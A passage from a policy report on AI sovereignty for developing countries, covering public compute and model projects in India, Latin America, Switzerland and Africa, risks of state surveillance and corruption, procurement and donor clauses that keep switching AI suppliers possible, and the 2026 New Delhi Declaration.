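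The mission's chief executive has said that India will need over 100,000 GPUs. But in October 2026 an official told Business Standard (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026) that demand in India was too low, and that suppliers would be free to sell to customers anywhere. In the latest round, the government plans to buy five years of computing time in advance on 10,000 more GPUs. If it pays the earlier average of ₹115 for every hour, the bill will be about ₹5,000 crore, more than the mission's entire computing budget. If users then take up only 22% of the hours, each hour used will cost the public about ₹520.

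The mission has still produced results. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, other teams have built speech and multilingual models, and public institutions have put 20 AI tools into use. The developers keep the intellectual property. The chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, so India depends on American designs as much as before. But the machines are in India and Indian companies run them, so a US government order would not switch them off.

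### Models paid for with public money

Latam-GPT is a language model for Latin America that anyone can download. The Chilean research centre CENIA presented it in February 2026 with CAF, the region's development bank, the Chilean government and Amazon's cloud company, according to Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026). It cost $550,000; CENIA paid about $300,000 and CAF $250,000. The team collected more than eight terabytes of data and built the first version on Amazon's cloud. Euronews (2026) reported plans to train later versions on a $5 million supercomputer at a university in northern Chile.

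Switzerland has spent far more on Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They published the training data and code as well as the weights. Their technical report estimates that training the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At the rent used earlier of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost nearly $18 million excluding salaries, over 30 times Latam-GPT's whole budget.

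Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had more than four million downloads by its first anniversary. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one engineer can download a model many times. Ibrahim found some real users, but also weaknesses on key tasks that make the model less competitive. The canton of Ticino uses a version of Apertus for in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*.

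Latam-GPT has achieved less so far. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told the news agency AFP that it has "no chance" against the major models, though a Chilean company plans to use it in customer service for airlines and shops (Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*). Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* adds that a large company could adapt its own model to the region at very little cost.

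A clinic can already download stronger models from private developers free of charge, so a public model needs some other advantage. It may handle a neglected language better, or disclose exactly what it was trained on, which a court may want to know. Apertus is also useful as insurance, because other countries could build on its published data and methods if private developers stopped releasing weights.

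### Countries that share computers or buy together

LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland, belongs to a joint European body called EuroHPC. It cost roughly €200 million, of which the European Union paid half, Finland about a quarter and a group of other countries the rest. Each country receives computing time in proportion to what it paid and decides who may use its share. LUMI has nearly 12,000 AMD chips, and researchers have used it to train several open models, including one for Finnish.

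Sharing can reduce the number of chips countries need. In a hypothetical case, five countries each need 100 chips for everyday work and 300 in the weeks when they are training a model. If each buys its own, they need 1,500 in total, and two-thirds sit idle on most days. If they share and agree that no more than two will train at once, 900 are enough. But four of the countries then depend on the fifth, which hosts the chips, and they need an agreement that it can't cut them off in a dispute.

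No African pool of AI computing seems to be serving ministries yet. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African countries proposed a $60 billion AI fund. The nearest working example is the UbuntuNet Alliance, through which university networks in eastern and southern Africa buy international bandwidth together. The national networks govern the alliance. AfricaConnect3, the project that supported it and two sister networks from 2019, had a budget of €37.5 million, of which the European Union paid €30 million. The alliance could perhaps buy computing time in the same way, but if the funding were split as it was for AfricaConnect3, its members would still depend on a foreign donor for four-fifths of the money.

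### Shared data

India's AIKosh platform offers datasets from government and other bodies to anyone who registers. It held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026. By December 2025 it had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, according to PIB, the government's press office. That is about three downloads per item, on a budget of roughly ₹200 crore. The ministry decides what goes on the platform, and veda.ng mentions criticism that it has not published a procedure for removing details that could identify people.

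Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps control of its data in the community instead. In 2018 it ran a competition in which people read out phrases in Māori, and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition, helped by a government grant of NZ$13 million over seven years. Outsiders can use the data only under a licence that requires them to respect Māori values and share the benefits.

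African Next Voices took the opposite approach. With $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, researchers recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and made the recordings openly available. A start-up in Nairobi can now use them to build a farming assistant without paying, but Google can also use them for free and has far more computing power to exploit them. A licence called NOODL, developed at the University of Pretoria, is meant to combine the two approaches: users in developing countries get free access, while those in rich countries are expected to give something back. It will work only if somebody can prove that a company has trained on the data without permission, which is hard.

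*AI's Political Impact* suggests people could pool their data in cooperatives and bargain over it together. The chapter mentions small pilots in India and Kenya, but there is little evidence so far on whether this approach would work at scale.

| Case | Budget | Use so far | Who governs it | Main foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore over five years | 22% of committed GPUs in use | India's electronics and IT ministry | American chips |
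| Latam-GPT | $550,000 | First commercial use planned | CENIA, with CAF and other partners | Amazon's cloud, for training |
| Apertus | Nearly $18 million for one training run, at market rent | Over four million downloads in a year | Two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre | American chips, for training |
| LUMI | About €200 million | Research and several open models | EuroHPC and the countries that paid | American chips |
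| AIKosh | About ₹200 crore | 26,000 downloads by December 2025 | India's electronics and IT ministry | Little, once users have the data |
| Te Hiku Media | NZ$13 million over seven years | Māori speech recognition | A Māori broadcaster | Chips, for training |

### The sovereignty trap

The World Bank doubts that such projects are a good use of scarce money if their aim is self-sufficiency. *AI's Political Impact* warns that the pursuit of AI sovereignty can become a "development trap", and it gives three reasons:

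- *Missed goals.* A country that builds its own data centre still buys the chips and much of the software abroad, and a new chip industry can rarely match the scale of the established one.
- *Political cost at home.* Residents of Johor in Malaysia are protesting against the rapid spread of data centres, and similar opposition has emerged in Brazil and Mexico. A company can take its project to another country, but a government that has promised a national data centre has to face the protests and pay for the delay.
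- *Fragmentation.* If every country builds its own version of everything, each loses the savings of a large market. The costs rise for all of them, and most of all for small countries, while the established companies go on selling chips to everyone.

The first criticism applies to India if the goal was independence from American chips. If the goal was to keep AI running after a foreign company withdraws, India has made some progress, since it now has local machines, operators and models. The unused GPUs are the more serious failure, because they cost money whatever the goal was.

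The risk of political backlash is mainly an argument against large data centres. A collection of Māori recordings does not disturb neighbours, and Latam-GPT's first version needed no new building. India's private suppliers also carry some of the risk that a government-owned centre would put on the state. But competing for data centres can also cost a government tax revenue. The chapter describes how India has promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, while it subsidises computing from Indian ones.

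The fragmentation argument depends on what countries duplicate. If 50 countries each trained a model like Apertus, they would spend about $900 million on computing for 50 similar models, although Apertus already covers more than 1,000 languages. They would do better to share one model and adapt it. But a collection of Wolof speech does not duplicate one in Quechua, and each makes every later model more useful. The chapter gives no estimate of how much fragmentation has raised prices so far. It does point out that Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has declared that "every country needs sovereign AI", would gain from national projects by selling them chips.

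The World Bank recommends that most countries take a path between dependence and self-sufficiency. It advises them to use several suppliers in each layer where they can, make sure the parts work together, choose open models where possible, govern their data well, and join other countries in setting standards and bargaining. Some choke points would remain. If a country buys each layer from a different country, the parts may not fit together and the supplier countries' rules may conflict.

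### Adopt, adapt, advance

In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the World Bank also proposes adopting existing tools first, then adapting them to local conditions and, over time, advancing towards frontier development. This order is meant to stop governments from paying for a frontier model before they have electricity and trained staff. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet connection.

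Adopted AI models often need to be adapted to local conditions. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 became much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. An AI tool that screens for eye disease in people with diabetes rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the clinics' lighting was unlike that in its training data. A local team can often fix such problems with new data or better lamps, which costs much less than building a new model.

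Few countries will reach the last stage if it means matching what the largest American companies spend. But the World Bank also counts smaller efforts as advancing, such as InkubaLM, which the African company Lelapa AI trained from scratch in five African languages. Malaysia assembled chips for decades before one of its companies launched a locally designed chip in 2025.

A country that adapts existing models before learning to train its own depends on what others allow it to adapt. According to the World Bank's own figures, the open share of newly released notable models has fallen steadily since 2020, so a country that delays learning to train may find fewer good models to start from. Training a small model early, as Lelapa did, costs little and gives engineers skills they can also use for adaptation.

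In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Sahdev argues that the Indian state should put its money into language data that no company will collect for it, because computing power gets cheaper every year without public help and a chip bought today will be outdated within a few years. This is a convincing criticism of buying years of GPU time in advance, but a less convincing reason to spend nothing on computing, because researchers need some to find out whether the data is any good.

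### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) accepts that most countries cannot build the whole AI stack but thinks they should still pursue sovereignty, defined as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. For Belli, this capacity rests on agency, interoperability and openness. Agency is the ability to make real choices, such as changing supplier, imposing conditions or adapting a system to local languages. Interoperability means that data, software and machines from different suppliers work together, which makes such choices affordable. Openness lets newcomers inspect and build on what exists.

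Belli acknowledges that each of these has limits. Interoperability is useless without another supplier to switch to. Large companies can build open components into their own closed products and keep most of the profit. A country without people who can modify or audit an open model still depends on others.

Belli proposes asking whether any project described as sovereign increases the country's ability to choose, reduces lock-in, and stays open without creating new weaknesses. These questions are meant to expose "sovereignty-washing", such as a national cloud that relies on a foreign provider. Developing Latam-GPT on Amazon's cloud does not necessarily mean it fails this test, because Amazon's part in the training ended when the model was finished, and users can run the weights elsewhere. A ministry that ran its daily service on the same cloud would depend on Amazon for as long as the service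 lasted.

Others have reached similar positions under different names. Brookings (2026) calls for "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer and spreads them across suppliers and partners. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "strategic partial sovereignty". Anthony (2025), in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut*, also favours agency as the goal. Tech Policy Press's *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* suggests that countries form blocs with common technical standards, because a global company can ignore one small market more easily than ten.

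These proposals are close to the World Bank's middle path, so the dispute is partly about the word "sovereignty". In practice, the two differ on public spending. Belli wants governments to fund national laboratories, specialised computing and "sovereign cloud layers" in selected areas, while the World Bank would have most countries put adoption and adaptation first. India's idle GPUs support the World Bank's position on timing. The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports Belli's, because a country with no machines or engineers of its own can't run a fallback when it loses a supplier. Both positions allow a small country to buy a modest amount of computing once it knows what it will run.

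### What India's payment system suggests

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is the best-known example of digital public infrastructure. A customer scans a shop's code with any approved app. The app sends the request to a central system, which instructs the customer's bank to pay and the shop's bank to accept the money within seconds. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company owned by banks, runs the system and sets the rules. Private companies compete to offer the apps.

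UPI handled more than 12 billion transactions in December 2023 and about 21.6 billion two years later, and nearly 500 million people were using it by mid-2025. But two apps carried most of the payments in December 2025: PhonePe, which is majority-owned by the American retailer Walmart, had about 45% of transactions, and Google Pay had about 35%. Customers pay nothing for most transfers, so an app needs a rich owner or another source of income. Both companies could afford years of cashback offers that smaller rivals could not match.

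NPCI announced in November 2020 that no app would be allowed more than 30% of transactions. It has twice postponed the deadline for the existing leaders, most recently in December 2024, when it moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. At its late-2025 share, PhonePe would have to turn away about a third of its payments to get below the cap. Few regulators would want to disrupt shopkeepers' payments that much, so another delay would not be surprising.

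The two companies still have less power than their share suggests. A PhonePe user can pay someone who uses Google Pay, and can switch apps without changing bank accounts. In March 2020 the central bank froze PhonePe's partner bank, and the app stopped working. Customers could still pay through other apps, and PhonePe resumed service through a different bank within about a day.

A health ministry could build something similar for AI. Clinics' applications would send questions in a standard format to a public gateway, which would remove patients' names and pass each question to one of several approved models. The ministry could then change models without rebuilding every application. Unlike a payment of 100 rupees, which is the same whichever app sends it, advice about the same child may differ between models, so the ministry would have to test each one.

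Judging by UPI, an open system will not by itself prevent a few companies from dominating the services built on it. If the ministry wants to limit any supplier's share, it should do so before the first contract, before nurses come to rely on a tool they might then lose. Requiring at least a tenth of questions to go to a second supplier would also keep a tested alternative in daily use.

### When the government holds the records

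A public gateway would give the government access to every clinic's questions. A state that takes over AI from a foreign company also takes over the power to misuse it, and for some people the state is the greater danger. A patient who asks about HIV in a country that criminalises homosexuality has more to fear from the local police than from a company in California. The clinic, the date and the patient's age may be enough to identify someone in a village, even without a name.

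Governments have often repurposed technology. *AI's Political Impact* reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import facial recognition and similar tools, especially after unrest, and that these tools suppress later protests. At least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019. During the pandemic, Israel used a phone-tracking system developed for counterterrorism to trace people who might have been exposed to the virus.

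Public ownership also creates a risk of corruption, because officials award the contracts. In Indonesia, investigators found that officials had rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre in exchange for kickbacks, costing the state an estimated 140.8 billion rupiah. A single public data centre can also be a choke point. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on the same national system disrupted more than 200 public bodies, and most of the data at the affected site had no backup.

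India may face a milder conflict of interest. The government is due to take a stake of 1% to 2% in Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. The stake would give the government a financial interest in one of the companies that compete for its support and contracts, though this is not evidence of favouritism. The deal could be good for taxpayers, since the reported subsidy is about $11 million and the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion.

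Several checks would reduce these risks:

- *Keep less.* The gateway deletes each question once it has been answered, and the patient's record stays at the clinic. Police can't demand a central log that doesn't exist.
- *Separate the operator from the police.* A body outside the interior ministry runs the service, and anyone who wants records needs a court order for a named person.
- *Publish the requests.* The operator reports every year how many times officials asked for data and how often it refused.
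- *Open the contracts.* The government publishes all bids, prices and owners, along with who received subsidised computing and how much they used.
- *Let outsiders look.* Auditors, journalists and patients' groups can inspect the system and complain to a regulator that the ministry can't dismiss.

Open contracts can work even under great strain. In Ukraine, Transparency International's DOZORRO project uses machine learning to find suspicious public tenders and passes complaints to the authorities. It has reviewed thousands of tenders since 2017. Investigators in Indonesia also caught officials.

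Most of these checks need courts and regulators that can refuse a minister's demands, and the countries where surveillance is most dangerous often lack them. Deleting data is the most dependable protection there because it doesn't rely on anyone behaving well later, although somebody still has to verify the deletion. If a donor can't get the deletion verified, it would be safer to support tools that run on a nurse's own device, or to leave sensitive subjects out of the public system.

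### What a small country could own, share or rent

Most developing countries cannot own the hardware, but they can still have a model of their own (Sadki, *You cannot download a data centre*, 2026). For a health ministry, Sadki describes sovereignty as the ability to choose, to leave and to judge. Judging whether a model is good enough takes people and test cases more than machines.

The smaller of the two invented ministries from earlier handles two million clinic visits a year. Renting an open model at half a cent a visit would cost it $10,000 a year. Its largest yearly expense would be two engineers, who would cost $72,000 at $3,000 a month each. Testing a model's safety would cost $350,000, but if five countries with similar guidelines shared the test, each would pay $70,000, plus something for checks in its own languages. The ministry would therefore save more by sharing the testing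 than by using a cheaper model.

| Layer | Own | Share | Rent or buy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few, in a small server for emergencies | Time on a regional machine, for training | The rest, with no realistic alternative |
| Data centres and cloud | A secure room with backup power | A regional centre, with copies in a second country | Everyday computing, from at least two hosts |
| Models | Downloaded copies of two open models from different countries | Fine-tuned versions for languages that cross borders | A closed model, where tests show that it is clearly better |
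| Data | Patient records, local guidelines and test cases | Speech and text collections, under agreed licences | Little |
| Applications | The instructions, the settings and a copy of the code | Common software for clinics and schools | Development work by local or foreign firms |
| People | Two or more engineers and a clinician who can judge the answers | A regional team for testing and security | Specialists, for short projects |

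The ministry could start with the data and people, since both keep their value when it changes models. The emergency server can wait until the engineers know which model they need to run on it. Regional computing will take longest because it needs a treaty, or at least a contract, between governments. A country that joins before it has any projects would pay for idle chips, as India does now.

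## Contract, data and competition rules that keep a change of supplier possible

The larger of the two invented ministries wants to buy an AI assistant for its clinics, which handle ten million visits a year. The leading supplier offers one free year, followed by three years at $0.04 a visit, or $1.2 million. In the earlier calculation, switching suppliers cost this ministry $1 million to retrain nurses, rebuild software and test the new model's safety. A good contract could remove most of that cost, but the ministry has to ask for the terms while several companies still want its business.

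### Before the ministry signs

In its call for bids, the ministry asks for software that works with at least two models from unconnected developers. The clinics' software sends every question in the same format, and a small adapter translates it for whichever model is in use. To test this, the ministry gives each bidder 50 invented patient cases, which the bidder runs through one model in the morning and another in the afternoon. If the swap works, the ministry won't have to rebuild the software when it changes supplier.

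Tech Policy Press recommends that public AI contracts require open interfaces and portability, but warns that these achieve little if one vendor holds the fine-tuning data. The ministry should therefore own every answer its clinicians correct. In Bihar, those corrections were the part of the work that Digital Green could have taken to another supplier.

The tender also has to settle the price after the free year. Education Week (2025) reported, for example, that OpenAI offered American teachers a version of ChatGPT that is free until June 2027. A school that builds its lessons around such a product needs to know what it will cost in July 2027. But a fixed price could hurt the buyer, because AI prices have been falling. The ministry would do better with a price ceiling and a right to the supplier's public price whenever that is lower. If the ministry can also leave after the free year without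 paying anything, the supplier gains little from giving the product away and then raising the price.

Bidders should quote the full cost, including training and the eventual move to another system. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* lists procurement that counts the full cost among OpenAI's own recommendations to governments.

### Limits on the supplier's use of data

American schools have a template for the data clause. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a binding agreement between AI companies and a training centre that the American Federation of Teachers runs. With one narrow exception for safety, a company that signs may not use pupils' or teachers' data to train or improve any model, even after removing names. It may still use anonymous technical data to fix faults and plan capacity.

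The agreement covers only products designed mainly for education, so the ban doesn't apply if a teacher pastes a pupil's essay into an ordinary office assistant, even if the school pays for that assistant. A health ministry should avoid this gap by listing the services its nurses use, whatever market the supplier designed them for.

Banning the supplier from training on clinic data prevents it from gaining a data advantage over competitors. This advantage is small for most clinic questions but can matter for speech in neglected languages. The ministry could also put recordings, with patients' consent, into a public collection so that no supplier has exclusive access to them.

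The ministry can't watch what happens on servers abroad, so it should also send less data, leaving out patients' names as Penda does. The contract can require zero retention, meaning the supplier keeps neither the question nor the answer after the session ends. The ministry then has to keep its own log to investigate mistakes.

### While the service runs

Every three months, the supplier hands over the patient records it holds, the prompts (the standing instructions to the model), the log of questions and answers, and the test cases with clinicians' verdicts. A technician then loads them into a different system. Without that step, the ministry may discover only when it changes supplier that the files are incomplete or that no other software can read them.

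The next clause deals with changes to the model. Apfel, in *Study*, reports that behind-the-scenes updates make it hard for American schools to know whether a product still works. In a review by the nonprofit EdReports, which the article covers, only one of ten vendors had outside evidence that its AI features improved results. The clinics' contract could require twelve months' notice before the supplier retires a model, with the old and new versions running side by side for the last three months. The supplier may charge for this, since it has to keep chips available for a model that its other customers no longer use.

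Once a year, some of the clinics run on the substitute model. If 5% of them use it for two weeks, it will handle about 19,000 visits. At a cent a visit, the model costs less than $200, and nearly all the expense is staff time. Engineers record how long the changeover takes and which functions fail. Clinicians compare the two models on the ministry's own test cases, because the most dangerous mistakes may not come up in two weeks of ordinary visits. If the changeover fails, the ministry withholds part of the software firm's fee until it works.

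When the ministry leaves, the supplier has to continue the service at the same price for six months, so clinics can move in groups and the ministry can pause the move if the new model does badly. The supplier then deletes the remaining data and confirms this in writing, though the ministry will largely have to trust that it has done so.

### What the clauses cost

The figures below cover the free year and the three paid years. They are assumptions, except for the $350,000 safety test, which comes from the earlier example.

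| Clause | What it prevents | Added cost | Added delay before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that works with two models | Rebuilding the software to leave | $50,000 | Three weeks |
| Price ceiling and free exit after the first year | High fees once nurses depend on the product | Perhaps a less generous free offer | One week |
| Ban on training with clinic data | A data advantage for the supplier | Perhaps a lost discount | One week |
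| Quarterly export | Loss of records, prompts and test cases | $20,000 | None |
| Notice of model retirement | A sudden move to an untested version | Perhaps a fee for the old model | None |
| Tested substitute and yearly exercise | A fallback that fails when needed | $470,000 | None, if testing follows the launch |

The total is $540,000, or 45% of the fees for the three paid years. The tested substitute accounts for $470,000 of this, which covers the first safety test and $30,000 a year for the exercise. Everything else comes to $70,000, about 6% of the fees.

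In return, leaving becomes much cheaper. Suppose the adapter cuts the cost of rebuilding from $250,000 to $50,000. Nurses keep the same screen, so retraining costs fall from $400,000 to $100,000. The substitute has already passed its main safety test, so it needs only a final $50,000 check. The total cost of leaving drops from $1 million to $200,000, which also lowers the most the supplier can overcharge over three years.

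The ministry would spend $540,000 to reduce its exposure by $800,000. On price alone, this is worthwhile only if there is at least a two-in-three chance that the supplier would otherwise take full advantage of that exposure. The price ceiling makes that much less likely and costs almost nothing, so the main reason for the substitute is the risk that the service stops or gets worse. If five countries shared the first safety test, each would spend $260,000 in total, and a one-in-three chance would be enough.

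### Auditing a system that runs abroad

An assistant that the ministry can replace may still give bad advice. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The contract therefore has to require an independent evaluation, which foreign suppliers have little reason to accept.

A government that doesn't host a supplier's data centre can't send inspectors or threaten its licence, so its main leverage is the threat to stop buying. This ministry's $400,000 a year is about four minutes of OpenAI's annualised revenue. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that organisations can easily deflect responsibility when the model's documents are in one country, its training systems in a second and the people it affects in a third, because each organisation can truthfully point to another.

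The Latin American cases show how much depends on who pays for the audit. One system, which scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk, was developed with an academic centre on another continent. The auditors got broad access to its data because the international institution that had funded the system asked for an inspection. They found that its headline score of 0.94 was misleading. The score measured how well the model ranked children by risk, and most children were easy to rank because they were never likely to enter care. At the threshold caseworkers used, the model flagged 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

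About three in every 1,000 children were in that group. At that rate, the 3.9 million would include about 11,700 of them, and the model would miss roughly 3,200. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. The auditors recommended corrections, but the commissioning institutions never released the report, so outsiders can't check whether they made any. An audit of a national system that matched job seekers to vacancies was also never released.

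The published audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system, found that the system most often underestimated the risk for women under 40, so any hospital that uses it can now warn its staff. The auditors consider the suppressed child-welfare findings more alarming.

Governments have more power over local users of a system than over its foreign developer. In 2022, a court in Buenos Aires ordered a technical examination of the city's facial recognition system. The law allowed searches only for people on a list of fugitives, but the examiners found searches for more than 15,000 others, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. Auditors also often need less from the developer than expected. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that records of what happened to people are usually more informative than the model's weights. A health ministry can collect such records itself by phoning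 patients, as researchers did in Nairobi.

The contract has to stop the supplier from blocking tests or publication. In its November 2026 education report, OpenAI itself advises evaluations that suppliers can't refuse, because the accounts and messages a supplier can count don't show whether pupils learn. Thousands of Estonian pupils activated their programme's app, but its net promoter score was −27.5, meaning far more respondents were unlikely to recommend it than likely to.

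A veto would also distort the evidence that did appear, because suppliers would tend to allow the studies they expected to be favourable. Medicine has had a similar problem. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, in which 57% of trials reported a benefit before researchers had to register their plans in advance and 8% did afterwards. OpenAI also has a commercial reason for its advice, since a company that expects good results gains from a test its rivals can't avoid. Chile's first paid contract with OpenAI will show whether the company accepts such a clause when it is the supplier.

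Brazil has shown that a government can evaluate an AI tool before buying it. A supplier is also much easier to persuade at that stage, because it still hopes to win the contract. *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (Vota, 2026) reports that the government let the economists Bruno Ferman, Lycia Lima and Flavio Riva choose by lot which of 178 public schools received Letrus, an AI tool that comments on pupils' essays. They compared a purely automatic version with one that added human graders, and both raised essay scores by about 0.09 standard deviations. The gain was modest, but officials learned that they needn't pay for the graders.

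### Conditions on grants and usage credits

Donors can ask for things that a small ministry can't. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year in funding specifically for AI in development. They know of no institution among these that requires independent evaluation. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets the safeguards for its lending, doesn't mention AI. Current AI, a public-interest fund that opened with $400 million in 2025, doesn't require evaluation of the systems it supports.

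Some funders pay for scrutiny voluntarily. The German development agency GIZ commissioned 13 short assessments of projects in Africa and Asia, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool that estimates coffee harvests in Uganda. The assessors found risks worth fixing in every system, and many of the remedies were cheap because the projects were young. But teams got no certificate, extra money or advantage in public tenders for making every change.

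Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose five commitments for grant agreements. Each grant should require and fund an independent evaluation, and the evaluation should measure effects on people. Funders should add AI risks to the checks they already make on applicants. Before anyone knows the results, funders should secure the right to publish them. They should also pay for open test materials that work with any model. If the Gates Foundation set aside 3% of its $1 billion commitment, evaluators would have $30 million.

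Usage credits need further conditions, because recipients can't spend them on a rival's model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that Anthropic's partnership with the Gates Foundation could leave a generation of services dependent on one commercial model. A donor could accept such credits on condition that:

- the recipient's software also works with a second model from another company;
- the supplier states the price that will apply when the credits run out;
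- part of the grant is cash, which the recipient may spend on any model;
- the recipient owns the prompts, corrected answers and test cases.

Donors would also have to enforce their conditions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that compliance with rules on open access to research passed 80% once funders tied it to grant payments. A foundation could hold back the last instalment of a grant until the evaluation is public. Paying for the evaluation could be a heavy burden for a small local firm, and conditions that foreign donors write alone can become another form of outside control. Using the grant to pay local evaluators reduces both problems.

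### Cloud-switching rules and competition law

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets a customer leave a cloud service with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The provider may charge the customer what the move costs it until 12 January 2027, after which switching must be free.

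This would save the clinics almost nothing. Ten million text records of five kilobytes each take up 50 gigabytes, which would cost $4.50 to move out of a cloud at a typical list price of nine cents a gigabyte. The fee matters for archives of X-rays or video. The ministry's main costs are rebuilding, retraining and retesting, and the Act does little about the last two. Providers may also withhold material that would reveal their trade secrets, which could include the weights of a closed model that the customer paid to fine-tune. Tech Policy Press' *The Path to a Sovereign Tech Stack* argues that regulation alone can't make changing suppliers easy and that governments also need skilled buyers.

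The EU Data Act has had some effect outside Europe. In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging customers worldwide for moving their data out when they leave. The Act's other protections apply only to customers in the EU. National authorities are responsible for enforcing them, and several countries had not appointed one when the Act took effect. A Kenyan ministry, for example, can't complain to these authorities, but it can copy the Act's time limits for switching suppliers into its own contract.

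South Africa has used competition law to keep a public chatbot running. GovChat let citizens report problems to their government through WhatsApp, and in 2020 WhatsApp's owner, Facebook, moved to disconnect it. Facebook said GovChat had broken its terms of use. In March 2021, about four months after GovChat asked for help, the Competition Tribunal ordered Facebook to leave it connected for the time being. A year later the Competition Commission referred the company, by then called Meta, for prosecution, alleging that it had abused a dominant position.

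The temporary order protected the service far sooner than a final judgment could have, though four months without the service would have been a long time for a clinic. In January 2026, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, also issued a temporary order requiring Meta to suspend new WhatsApp terms that shut out other companies' general-purpose AI chatbots.

WhatsApp has so many users in both countries that Meta had a lot to lose there. A model developer with a few local customers and no local office would have less reason to obey. A competition case also requires evidence that a company is dominant and has abused its position, but even a supplier with many rivals can lock in a ministry. Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient, and wants public bodies to have enough technical skill to inspect systems and change providers.

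Domestic rules can also have little effect. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered have done so, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard.

### When the buyer is small

A supplier can refuse these terms. It may not want to negotiate with a ministry that pays $400,000 a year, and it can offer its standard contract or nothing. Many public agencies also lack the expertise to check vendors' claims and prices, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. A ministry without a specialist lawyer may not know which terms to ask for.

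The clauses in the table would delay the launch by about five weeks, during which the clinics would see about 960,000 patients. At the Nairobi trial's adjusted estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the delay would lead to about 4,800 more failures. The trial's range of uncertainty runs from 12,500 more failures to 960 fewer, so the delay might do no harm. The ministry can reduce any harm by starting in a few clinics as soon as it has agreed on the price ceiling and the right to leave, and settling the other clauses during the free year.

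Standard clauses reduce the time and expertise needed to write a contract. Australia has built model AI clauses into the website through which its agencies buy technology, so officials see them while making a purchase. Under the American schools standard, any US school district can request the same protections from a company that has signed, and the company must make them available within 90 days of the agreement taking effect. Microsoft has accepted the rules, according to Sparks (2026) in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*. The union's president said at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness", according to Gioino (2026) in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*.

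These companies had unusual reasons to cooperate, since all three helped to fund the academy that wrote the standard, and the union behind it represents a large share of their potential customers. The agreement lasts only two years unless both sides renew it, and nobody has yet tested it in a serious dispute. Schools outside the United States can't invoke it, but a ministry in Ghana could attach the same text to its tender. The supplier has already done the legal and technical work, so it would find it harder to justify refusing Ghanaian pupils what it has promised American ones.

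Joint purchasing adds bargaining power. Together, ten ministries of this size would pay $4 million a year, a small sum to a leading developer but enough for a cloud company or a smaller developer to compete for. Belli recommends joint procurement but warns that differing interests and unequal technical capacity make collective action hard to sustain. Countries could begin by using the same clauses and test cases but signing separate contracts, so that one government's withdrawal wouldn't stop the others.

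Even this may be too expensive for the smaller invented ministry, whose two million visits a year bring the supplier only $240,000 over three paid years. If five such countries shared the adapter, the first safety test and the yearly exercise, each would still spend about $124,000, roughly half of what it pays for the service. The ministry would do better to ask for the cheap clauses and rent an open-weight model that several companies host. It could then switch to the same model on another company's servers, with only a short check of the new host instead of a second full safety test.

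## International agreements on access to AI and on who decides

A ministry's contract binds its supplier but not the supplier's government, and few importing countries can bargain for much on their own. Governments could in principle solve both problems by promising each other access to AI, money to build with and a share in decisions. They produced several texts on these subjects in 2026, most of which are voluntary.

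### The New Delhi Declaration

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of government summits that began in Britain in 2023. About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final declaration, which covers seven themes, including scientific research and energy efficiency.

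Under the heading "Democratizing AI Resources", the signatories recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get. They also "take note of" two voluntary initiatives. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework for promoting access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation. The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform meant to help countries copy and expand AI projects that have worked elsewhere.

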